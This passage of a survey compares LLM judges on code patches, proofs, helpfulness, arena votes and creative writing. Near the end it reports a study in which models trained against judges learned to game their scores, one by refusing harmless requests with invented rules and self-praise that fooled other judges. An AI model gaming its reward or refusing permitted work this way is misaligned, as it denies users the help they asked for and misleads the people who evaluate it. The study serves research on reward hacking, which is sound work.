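Off-the-shelf judges are still unreliable on patches. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge scores a correct patch above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, GPT-5.4 reached 75.9% and three other unmodified models reached 69.4% to 73.2%. All four beat the existing trained judges, the best of which reached 66.7%. But on patches from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, GPT-5.4 fell to 59.5%, below one trained judge's 62.9%. A new 9B judge that Zeng and colleagues trained to search the repository scored 81.0% and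 72.1% on the two sets. It also had a correct patch for reference, so its scores don't show how much the search alone helped.

Even an imperfect judge can help choose among patches. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose from three patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices resolved 78.2% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for Opus alone, a difference of seven issues. A perfect judge would have reached 84.4%.

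Running the code can catch mistakes that LLM judges make about security fixes. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), LLM judges agreed with tests on about 80% of patches. They could overlook errors that stop a program from running, and they sometimes rejected a working fix because it looked different from the reference fix.

### Code that works and code that people prefer

Two programs can both work while one is easier to read or fits better into an existing project. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could predict which response a developer had chosen. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings: automatic code completion, requested edits and programming chats. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the judge's verdict stayed the same after the responses swapped places.

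| Judge | Kind | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 53.8 | 54.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ordinary | 62.0 | 51.8 | 66.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning | 57.5 | 53.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 62.7 | 53.4 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 65.7 | 52.0 | 65.2 |

The reasoning models beat GPT-4o on completions, but Llama does about as well as GPT-5 on completions and slightly better than all three reasoning models on chat. None of the judges does much better than guessing on edits. Noisy labels may explain some of this, since the majority vote of a group of annotators matched the developer's choice on only 67% of edits and 70% of chats. It matched on 83% of completions, so a better judge could still improve a lot on that task, but each figure comes from just 30 examples.

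Mittal and colleagues also compared what judges and developers seemed to value. For completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to clarity. In one example, a developer chose a function that set out its starting case explicitly, while five of eight judges preferred a shorter version that left it implicit. In chats, judges favoured longer explanations than developers did.

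The view about taste would predict a preference for long explanations. But the researchers point out that clarity may depend on a team's conventions, which the judge often can't see, and more reasoning can't supply them.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the working program in 79% of CodeJudgeBench's generation pairs, but its consistent verdicts matched developers' choices on only 68% of completions and 54% of edits. These results make it unlikely that programming knowledge alone explains why reasoning judges do well on code.

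## Judging with a reference answer, and judging proofs

Researchers can test whether judges re-solve problems or check steps more cleanly in mathematics than in code, because they can control whether the judge has the answer. If reasoning judges lead because they solve more of the problems, their lead should disappear when every judge is given the answer. If they lead because they are better at checking steps, they should keep most of that lead whenever the judge has to assess the working.

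Comparing final answers doesn't work for proofs. The problem states the conclusion, so a good proof and a bad one end with the same line, and the judge has to check the earlier steps for flaws. A complete reference proof helps only partly, because a valid proof can take a different route.

### Supplying the answer

Giving a judge the answer is a practice older than reasoning models. In the MT-Bench study of 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often misgraded mathematics problems that it could solve. It failed in 14 of 20 test gradings with the default prompt, and in 6 when instructed to work out its own answer before grading. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the candidate's answer, and put that solution into the grading prompt as a reference. They instructed the judge to compare the two answers first, then identify and correct any mistakes. With this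 method, it failed in 3 gradings.

GPT-4 wrote these references itself, so they did not make it better at solving the problems. They helped because GPT-4 had solved each problem before it saw the candidate's mistakes, which it otherwise tended to copy. The result shows that comparing answers is a good method for an ordinary judge, although it is based on only 20 gradings.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 model responses that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Judges had trouble grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, and the researchers recommend giving them a correct answer written by a person. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when it had good references than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model. The re-solving view predicts this, since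 a good reference should make up for a judge's weakness at solving the problem. But neither judge is a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't show whether long reasoning still helps once the judge has the correct answer.

*VerifyBench* (2025) focuses on judging with references and also finds that they matter a good deal. Its answers include numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice options and short pieces of text. With the reference in hand, a judge only has to match a letter on a multiple-choice item, but it may need several lines of algebra to decide whether two expressions are equal. A reasoning judge could therefore keep some of its lead on algebraic items without checking any of the candidate's steps. This may partly explain why a reference only halved the thinking judge's lead in the tests of small Qwen3 models.

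### Proofs marked right or wrong

A correct answer is weak evidence of a correct proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how models' scores on competition problems with final answers change when the working must also be valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%, although both had found the right answer about equally often.

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six reasoning models, for 1,010 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Thirteen judges, who had all reached at least the final stages of IMO selection, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs each had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, which makes these labels far more reliable than most preference data.

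The researchers tested language models as judges on 292 of the proofs. Of these, 36% were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would score 64%. The table gives accuracy from a single reading, first without a correct solution in the prompt and then with one.

| Judge | Kind | Without solution | With solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 61.4 | – |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 70.7 | 75.4 |
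| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Reasoning | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 85.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 89.3 | 89.0 |

GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a judge that rejects everything, while most of the reasoning models scored above 80%. GPT-5 reached 90.8% with a majority vote over five readings, matching the human labels about as closely as a second person would. A perfect judge would score only about 95%, because some of the labels are wrong.

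Giving the seven reasoning judges a correct solution raised their accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and Dekoninck and colleagues found none of the changes significant. They ran this test to see whether judges benefit from having met the problems in training, but it also bears on whether judges grade by re-solving the problem. Models often failed on these problems, as only 43% of the proofs in the whole corpus are correct. If judges relied on their own solutions, a correct one should have helped them with the many problems they couldn't solve. If they instead check the candidate proof, the small gain is easy to explain, because the solution doesn't show where the proof went wrong.

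No ordinary model judged with the solution, which is a large gap in the test because GPT-4.1 might have caught up if it had received it. R1-Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the judges that received the solution, did gain the most, though by less than the margin of error on a single score.

Except for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the judges were also less accurate on their own proofs. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of all proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.4% of its own correctly, compared with 85.4%. Both views can explain this. A judge that re-solves the problem may repeat its mistake, and a judge that checks steps may still accept the false claim that caused it.

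### Cheap judges with reference solutions

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tests whether a judge needs to be a leading model when it has a correct proof to read. The study used IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 attempts at 30 problems, with expert marks from 0 to 7. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution, the candidate proof and general grading guidelines, but not the problem's detailed marking scheme. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human pass or fail decisions on 200 of the attempts, and the cost of grading them.

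| Judge | Agreement (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 84.0 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | $0.71 |
| Fails everything | 71.5 | – |

Two of the three cheap, open-weight models did at least as well as the two expensive ones. GPT-OSS-120B's figure was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, but Grayzel shows that the conclusion also holds with averages. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were no worse than the expensive models within a margin of five points, while Gemma-4-31B was measurably worse. The sample is too small to rank the top four, and across all 1,000 attempts DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat GPT-OSS-120B.

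The result is more informative when compared with a study without references. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Grayzel, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than leading ones when no judge had a reference. They suggest that a reference saves the judge some work. That fits the re-solving view, though the two studies used different proofs and models.

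All five judges in the table reasoned before answering, however, so the table compares strong reasoning models with weak ones. A smaller test in the same paper varied the amount of reasoning. On a separate sample of 200 attempts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort and 84% at its highest effort. The paper's totals imply that failing every attempt would have scored 68.5% on that sample, so at minimal effort the model barely beat that baseline, even with a correct proof to refer to.

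This result is hard to explain on the re-solving view. The model had the same weights and the reference solution at both settings, yet reasoning still added 12 points. Evidently, reasoning helps with checking a long proof against a reference even when the problem is already solved. More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% both at its default setting, where it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and at high effort, where it used about 10,400.

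### Errors planted in Olympiad solutions

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of judging with and without references. It uses the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each with a correct solution and a scheme that assigns seven points to parts of the proof. To make each candidate proof, the researchers drew a target mark at random and added flaws to the correct solution until it deserved that mark. One problem, for example, asks for a proof about the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n*, and its scheme gives a point for a formula for each digit. A candidate proof that uses the formula without justifying it could lose that point even though the rest of the text is correct.

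The resulting 48 solutions contain 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Two experts marked the solutions independently. Planting errors lets the researchers control what is wrong with each proof, but it also makes most candidates look very much like the reference solution.

They tested 20 models, though not every model in every condition. In the "full" setting, the judge has the reference solution and the marking scheme, and in the "blind" setting it has only the problem and the candidate solution.

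Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two graders' marks on the same solutions:

κ = 1 − *D* / *D*₀

*D* is the average squared difference between the two marks, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. *D*₀ is what *D* would be if one grader's marks were shuffled at random among the solutions. If *D* is 3 and *D*₀ is 10, κ is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. κ is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when the judge gives every solution the same mark.

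The two experts reached 0.76 on these solutions. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 0.69 with thinking on, a reference provided, and marks averaged over 16 attempts. Without a reference, no model exceeded 0.53.

These figures probably understate the experts' lead. The experts' marks differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while the closest model's marks differed from the human marks by 1.23. The experts' average squared difference was about 1.2, and the models' results imply a *D*₀ of around 10 for this set, which would give the experts a κ of nearly 0.9. Ospanov and colleagues may have calculated the experts' κ differently, for example one problem at a time.

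The table shows the average over single attempts. "Bias" is how many points the judge's mark lies above the human mark, so a negative number means the judge is too severe.

| Judge | κ, blind | κ, full | Bias, blind | Bias, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 0.05 | 0.29 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
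| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 0.46 | 0.61 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off | 0.07 | 0.23 | −2.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking on | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

Thinking raised κ in all three matched pairs, with and without a reference. The average gain was 0.29 without a reference (blind) and 0.26 with one (full). If judges succeeded by re-solving the problem, the gain with a reference should be close to zero. (The paper's text gives the loss from turning thinking off as 0.05 to 0.20, but its tables show losses of 0.32 and 0.40 for the DeepSeek models in the full setting.)

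With the reference, the gain shrank by about half for the Claude pair, shrank a little for the DeepSeek-V3.2 pair, and grew for the DeepSeek-V4-Flash pair. The comparison used only 48 solutions to six problems, so none of these changes is reliable by itself. The blind setting may also not have been fully blind, because the official solutions were public and newer models could have learned them in training.

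A judge could also find planted errors without solving the problem or checking the solution. Each candidate is a copy of the reference with errors added, so the judge could compare the two texts side by side and look closely wherever they differ. Thinking would help with that too. A blind judge has no reference to compare against, but it may be re-solving the problem. A better test would have the same judges mark candidates written from scratch by a model or a student, with and without a reference.

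Several judges did worse with the reference. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.45 to 0.29, and Qwen3-8B, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini also fell. Ospanov and colleagues report that the smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented things about it. They also think the marking scheme encouraged these judges to award a point wherever the candidate's text resembled an item in the scheme.

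Results from the team's own grading method suggest that a judge can grade better than a single attempt shows. The model writes a defence of each mark from 0 to 7, then acts as a referee and rates how fair the defences are, rating the promising ones more often. Compared with a majority of 16 attempts using the best older prompt for each model, this raised κ in the full setting from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, without any training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best judge, stayed at 0.66.

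The gap between models and experts also depends on the source of the planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 add errors to another 200 solutions following a set recipe, and used the mark each altered solution was meant to receive as its label. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and a reference reached 0.77 on these solutions, while two experts who marked a sample of 50 agreed with each other at 0.78.

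### What a reference replaces

Across these studies, a reference removes some advantages almost entirely and barely touches others.

| Advantage | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, Qwen3-4B on mathematics and code | 19 points | about 10 points |
| Leading models over cheap ones, proofs marked pass or fail | about 10% | none over the best two cheap models |
| Thinking, average of three models, marks for proofs | 0.29 (κ) | 0.26 (κ) |

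The middle row compares reasoning models of different strength, while the other two each compare a model with and without reasoning. Plausibly, a reference replaces the ability to solve a hard problem, which strong models have more of, but doesn't replace reading a long argument closely, which a model does mostly while it thinks. If so, the re-solving view explains why a weaker reasoning model can catch up with a stronger one, and the checking view explains why a model that doesn't think remains a poor judge of proofs even when it has the solution. The first row lies between the others, perhaps because it mixes mathematics, where a short answer is often enough to tell whether a response is correct, with code, where it isn't.

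### Lenient and severe judges

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. A lenient judge rewards bad proofs in training, while a severe one discards good ones.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake on university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, and 48 specialists spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Seven unmodified models then marked the same proofs using rubrics written for each problem. A mark of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass, and the specialists passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table's last column, and the rates at which GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama failed sound proofs, were calculated from other figures in the paper.

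| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the pass rate closest to the specialists', but only because it wrongly passes about as many proofs as it wrongly fails. It passes two in five of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, a reasoning model and the best judge in the study, passes almost as many of them.

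The reasoning model leads DeepSeek-V3 by only about three points, whereas GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by 28 in the Open Proof Corpus. The small lead counts against a strong version of the checking view. It may be small because a rubric written for the problem specifies which steps an ordinary judge should examine, but the models, problems and proofs all differ between the two studies.

The re-solving view explains well why judges are lenient when they don't think. A judge that looks for resemblance to a known solution will give credit to a flawed copy of it. The two DeepSeek models did this with thinking off in the tests with planted errors, marking about two points too high. When they had no reference and couldn't solve the problem, they had nothing to compare the candidate with, and marked two and a half to three points too low. The view explains less well why thinking brought DeepSeek-V3.2 within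 one point of the human marks in both conditions. Better checking would explain that, since a judge that can follow the argument relies less on resemblance.

Even a judge that is good at checking proofs still has to decide which omissions are acceptable, since most proofs skip steps. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked proofs about 0.15 lower than the specialists, who let proofs omit routine steps that the judges required. In combinatorics, Llama marked proofs 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max marked them 0.30 too high. Gonzalez and colleagues think these two judges rewarded arguments that merely looked rigorous. Both did give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

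They also tried a stricter rubric, which penalises a proof for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the human marks fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that detailed instructions have little effect on it. But the specialists had marked by the more permissive rubric, so a judge that followed the strict one should have agreed with them less. The small change could mean that the judge did not follow the instruction, or that the instruction applied to few of the proofs.

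Some apparent leniency comes from the marks a test allows. Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. In 32 of the 45 cases where all three cheap models passed a proof that the expert had failed, the expert's mark was 4 or 5, so the closest mark a judge could give was a pass. Experts also differ over partial credit. The two who marked the damaged USAMO solutions gave the same mark only 58% of the time, even though they had a marking scheme and every problem had a correct solution.

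## Judging helpfulness and writing

A helpful reply has to do several things at once. Suppose a user asks for three vegetarian dinners, each ready in thirty minutes, in a table. A judge can count the dinners, look for meat and, with some knowledge of cooking, recognize that dried chickpeas won't be ready in time. It can't check in the same way whether the reply sounds friendly, or whether this user wanted full recipes or just ideas.

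Scoring the checkable parts of helpfulness separately can help show whether noisy labels or matters of taste explain the small gains from reasoning.

### Instructions, facts and relevance

RewardBench 2 scores factuality, focus (staying on topic) and precise instruction following separately. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified models as judges on these categories, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a page of written guidance added. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the guidance for each category after seeing 100 labelled examples. The judges were tested on the remaining items, where guessing would score 25%.

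| Judge | Factuality | Focus | Precise instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.8 | 74.8 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, with guidance | 59.0 | 85.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 | 74.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with guidance | 64.3 | 80.5 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 88.6 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with guidance | 84.4 | 92.3 | 76.1 |

The judges do worst on precise instruction following, although a simple program can check every constraint in that category. The two small models score barely above guessing. Guidance raises DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 31 points, far more than chance could explain even with only 60 test items left in the category. Without guidance on what to prioritize, the model probably detected broken constraints but still chose responses that were better in other ways.

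DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved on factuality even though a page of general advice can't supply the facts behind 375 different questions. It must already have known enough to reject many of the wrong answers it had accepted before. The guidance may also have taught it what the benchmark's wrong answers tend to look like.

Judges benefit less from criteria that a model writes for each request. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubric before judging, its average on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to the model writing the rubric from the request alone, so that it often left out whatever distinguished the responses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average hardly changed with its own rubrics, but its score on precise instruction following rose by 12 points and its factuality score fell by 4.

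None of these figures isolates the effect of thinking. The closest matched comparison is the earlier test on RewardBench's Chat-Hard, where thinking made Qwen3-4B almost 19 points more accurate. The worse response in that set usually departs from the instruction, which suggests that reasoning can help with the checkable parts of helpfulness. Telling the judge which part matters most can also help.

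### Current judges on arena votes

*JudgeProfile*, from September 2026, is the broadest recent comparison, covering 21 judges on 17 collections of response pairs. Each cell in its full tables has two figures. The first is the accuracy of the off-the-shelf judge. The second is the accuracy after the researchers used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or warmth.

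The JudgeBench column covers 154 pairs, the quarter that remained after the researchers used three quarters of their 617 pairs to learn the weights. Those 617 were nearly all of the 620 pairs built from GPT-4o's and Claude's answers. The researchers took each verdict from only one ordering of the two answers, so guessing gives 50% and the scores aren't comparable with those in the original JudgeBench paper.

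The table below gives only initial figures. IF-RewardBench tests whether judges can tell which response follows instructions better. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, while the last two columns use people's votes from the arena website.

| Judge | JudgeBench | IF-RewardBench | UltraFeedback | Arena-Expert | Arena-140K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 | 65.3 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
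| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.7 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 63.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2 | 57.9 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 53.0 | 77.0 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9 | 49.0 | 73.9 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 60.4 | 40.1 | 69.4 | 61.0 | 57.9 |

These judges differ by 30 points on JudgeBench and by 25 on following instructions, but by less than 5 on Arena-Expert. Although following instructions is part of being helpful, the gap between judges here is more like the gap on mathematics than the gap on arena votes.

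On JudgeBench, the ordinary models Gemma 3 and Llama 4 both beat R1-Distill-32B, which always reasons at length, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the table's ranking. Size doesn't either, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beats a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion by ten points. Whether each model thought before its verdict might explain part of that gap, but no model appears in the table both with and without thinking.

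Still, the table can be used to test whether label noise explains the smaller gap on Arena-140K. Qwen3.6-27B leads Gemma-3-27B by 24 points on JudgeBench and by 2 on Arena-140K. If the true lead were 24 points on both, random errors could shrink it to 2 only if about 46% of the arena votes were wrong. No judge could then expect to score above 54%, but both score above 62%. Errors concentrated on close calls could produce these figures, but only if the votes on most pairs were nearly random, in which case most pairs would have no better response for a judge to find.

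### Whether arena scores have reached the human ceiling

The highest score for an unmodified judge on Arena-140K is 65.4%, from Gemma-4-31B. If 13% to 22% of arena votes are mistaken, as earlier estimates suggest, a perfect judge would score 78% to 87%, which leaves much room for improvement. But those estimates came from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. Recent arena pairs probably include more responses of similar quality, which would make votes harder to predict and lower the score a perfect judge could reach.

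*JudgeProfile* doesn't measure that ceiling. Its seven human raters chose the same response 62.1% of the time, close to the judges' scores, but they saw only 23 pairs. The researchers picked 21 of these because language models disagreed about them, and only one came from the arena collections.

Qwen3.6-27B reached 67.2% on Arena-140K after learning weights from 3,000 labelled votes, so the highest achievable score is at least about 67%. Unmodified judges probably score below that maximum, but nobody can say by how much until several people vote on the same recent pairs.

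### Noticing qualities and weighing them

Judges can agree on how two responses differ and still disagree on which is better. When 19 judges compared two home workout plans, all of them rated the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated the first more insightful. Yet eight preferred the first plan and eleven preferred the second. Similarly, human raters comparing advice about stand mixers agreed on all three qualities in the questionnaire but split evenly on which answer was better.

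Across the whole collection, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. That figure includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer regardless of which response came first, about 22% of the total. Without this filter, judges agreed on qualities no more often than on winners, so the high average is partly due to selecting easy comparisons.

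When judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 96% of the time on which was wordier, 95% on which was funnier and about 90% on which was warmer. They agreed only 64% of the time on which was more accurate and 66% on which had the more correct final answer. So judges disagree most about the things that reasoning could settle. Their remaining disagreement about wordiness and warmth is over how much each should count.

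A judge often can't work out from two responses which standard it is supposed to apply, however long it reasons about them. Choosing the wordier response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a collection labelled by a language model, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K, which uses benchmark labels.

The weights can matter a great deal. On MT-Bench, the unmodified Qwen3.5-397B matched only 51.3% of the votes, little better than guessing. With weights learned from other MT-Bench votes, its judgments about the 87 qualities predicted 80.2% of the votes, about the rate at which people agree with each other on that benchmark. Noise in the votes therefore can't explain the low first score. Some of the improvement may be specific to MT-Bench, because it has only 80 questions and the same material appears in both halves of the data.

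Learned weights didn't always help. On Arena-Expert, they lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 63.3% to 61.5%. The researchers acknowledge that a single set of weights can't account for differences between users, such as whether they want a detailed answer or a short one. A reasoning judge could in principle infer these preferences from the request, but the narrow range of scores on Arena-Expert gives little evidence that current judges do this well.

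### Writing with the errors removed

Most preference datasets mix taste with correctness. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts include poems, stories, scripts, advertisements and eulogies.

Two writing instructors drafted the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and 20 models wrote five responses to each. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or failure to follow the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 means correct but formulaic and 3 means creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different.

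Fourteen unmodified models were asked to choose the better text for creativity, style and emotional effect. The table shows the eight whose type is clear. Four of the other six can work with or without long reasoning.

| Judge | Kind | English (1,200) | Chinese (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Ordinary | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Thinking | 61.0 | 56.0 |
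| Doubao-1.6-thinking | Reasoning | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| Doubao-1.5-Lite | Ordinary | 53.7 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| o3 (high effort) | Reasoning | 48.1 | 42.0 |

An ordinary model has the best English score, while o3 at high effort does no better than guessing. Ying and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives no systematic advantage, and report a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy. That correlation means little because they classify DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models, although all three reason at length.

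The scores are better evidence, but they don't include a matched pair of reasoning and ordinary models. ByteDance's models come closest, and their results conflict. Doubao-1.6-thinking scores 10 points below the older, ordinary Doubao-1.5-Pro in English, but 11 points above Seed-1.6, which adjusts how much it thinks. The test therefore shows that strong reasoning models can be poor judges of writing, but it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause.

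Label noise is probably not the main reason for the low scores. One trained judge, a 7B model from the RM-R1 family, matched 81.8% of the English labels. If label errors are random, at most about 18% of the labels can be wrong, and a true gain of 15 points would still measure at least 9.5 points, which is easy to detect with 1,200 pairs. But this argument relies on one surprising result, since two other RM-R1 judges, both built on models with long reasoning, scored only 56.8% and 62.5%. The paper's summary attributes the 81.8% to trained reasoning judges in general, although only one of the three scored that high.

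Some scores are too low to be explained by guessing. On 600 Chinese pairs, a judge with no relevant skill should score within four points of 50%, but o3 scored 42.0% and o4-mini 43.5%. Either they must have preferred something the annotators disliked, or the order of the texts may have influenced them, since the described procedure doesn't include swapping the responses. On Chinese promotional writing, o3 agreed with the annotators only 28% of the time. All 14 judges fell below 50% there, including the ordinary models, so long reasoning wasn't necessary for a judge to score below chance.

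Length could be one cause, since the paired texts are less closely matched in length than the paper claims. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the two texts in each pair were always about equally long. The differences between genres also call for caution because the samples are small. o3 scored 72.0% on English poetry and 21.7% on English scripts, but judging by the percentages, there were only 25 poems and 23 scripts.

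*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 of these pairs as the creative writing test in a newer benchmark, LongJudgeBench. The benchmark reuses the labels, so its results measure how well newer judges match the same annotators' preferences, but not whether other readers would share them.

### Judges that train other models

A judge's mistakes matter more when another model learns from them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an unmodified reasoning model, as correct. This removes disagreement between people, but it makes "better" mean closer to gpt-oss-120b's opinion.

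They first tested judges on fixed pairs of responses:

| Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts | 90.0 | 94.8 |

On ordinary requests, reasoning raised the unmodified model's agreement with gpt-oss-120b by about five points, though some of that gain may come from the two models reasoning in similar ways. Training a model to apply gpt-oss-120b's standards, without reasoning, added ten points. When Qwen3-14B scored single responses without reasoning, a rubric from gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement from 42 to 61, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

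Next, the researchers used their trained judges to train three small models by reinforcement learning. The small models trained with non-reasoning judges earned almost perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. They had learned to get high scores from their judges without improving. Larger judges only delayed this, and rubrics didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses of the most successful model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found it was refusing harmless requests. It invented a rule that forbade each request, then added text praising its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 responses they inspected did this. gpt-oss-120b gave such responses high marks even though its prompt warned about attempts to manipulate the score, and further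 changes to the prompt didn't fix the problem.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged responses on the Arena-Hard benchmark but had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section, the Llama model scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8% on that section and came within a point of o3 on the hard prompts.

These experiments bear only indirectly on off-the-shelf judges, because the judges used for training had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Reasoning judges that learned only from its verdicts led to the same failure as judges without reasoning. Judges with longer reasoning, at about 980 tokens per verdict instead of 43, also led to better results as scored by gpt-oss-120b. When an unmodified Qwen3-4B with reasoning was the training judge, the scores it gave rose quickly, but gpt-oss-120b's scores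 improved only to a limited extent.

However, both models fooled by the finished responses were unmodified. One was an ordinary model and the other a reasoning model working at high effort. A person would have seen immediately that the user had asked for an essay and not received one, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a matter of taste.

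## Judging safety

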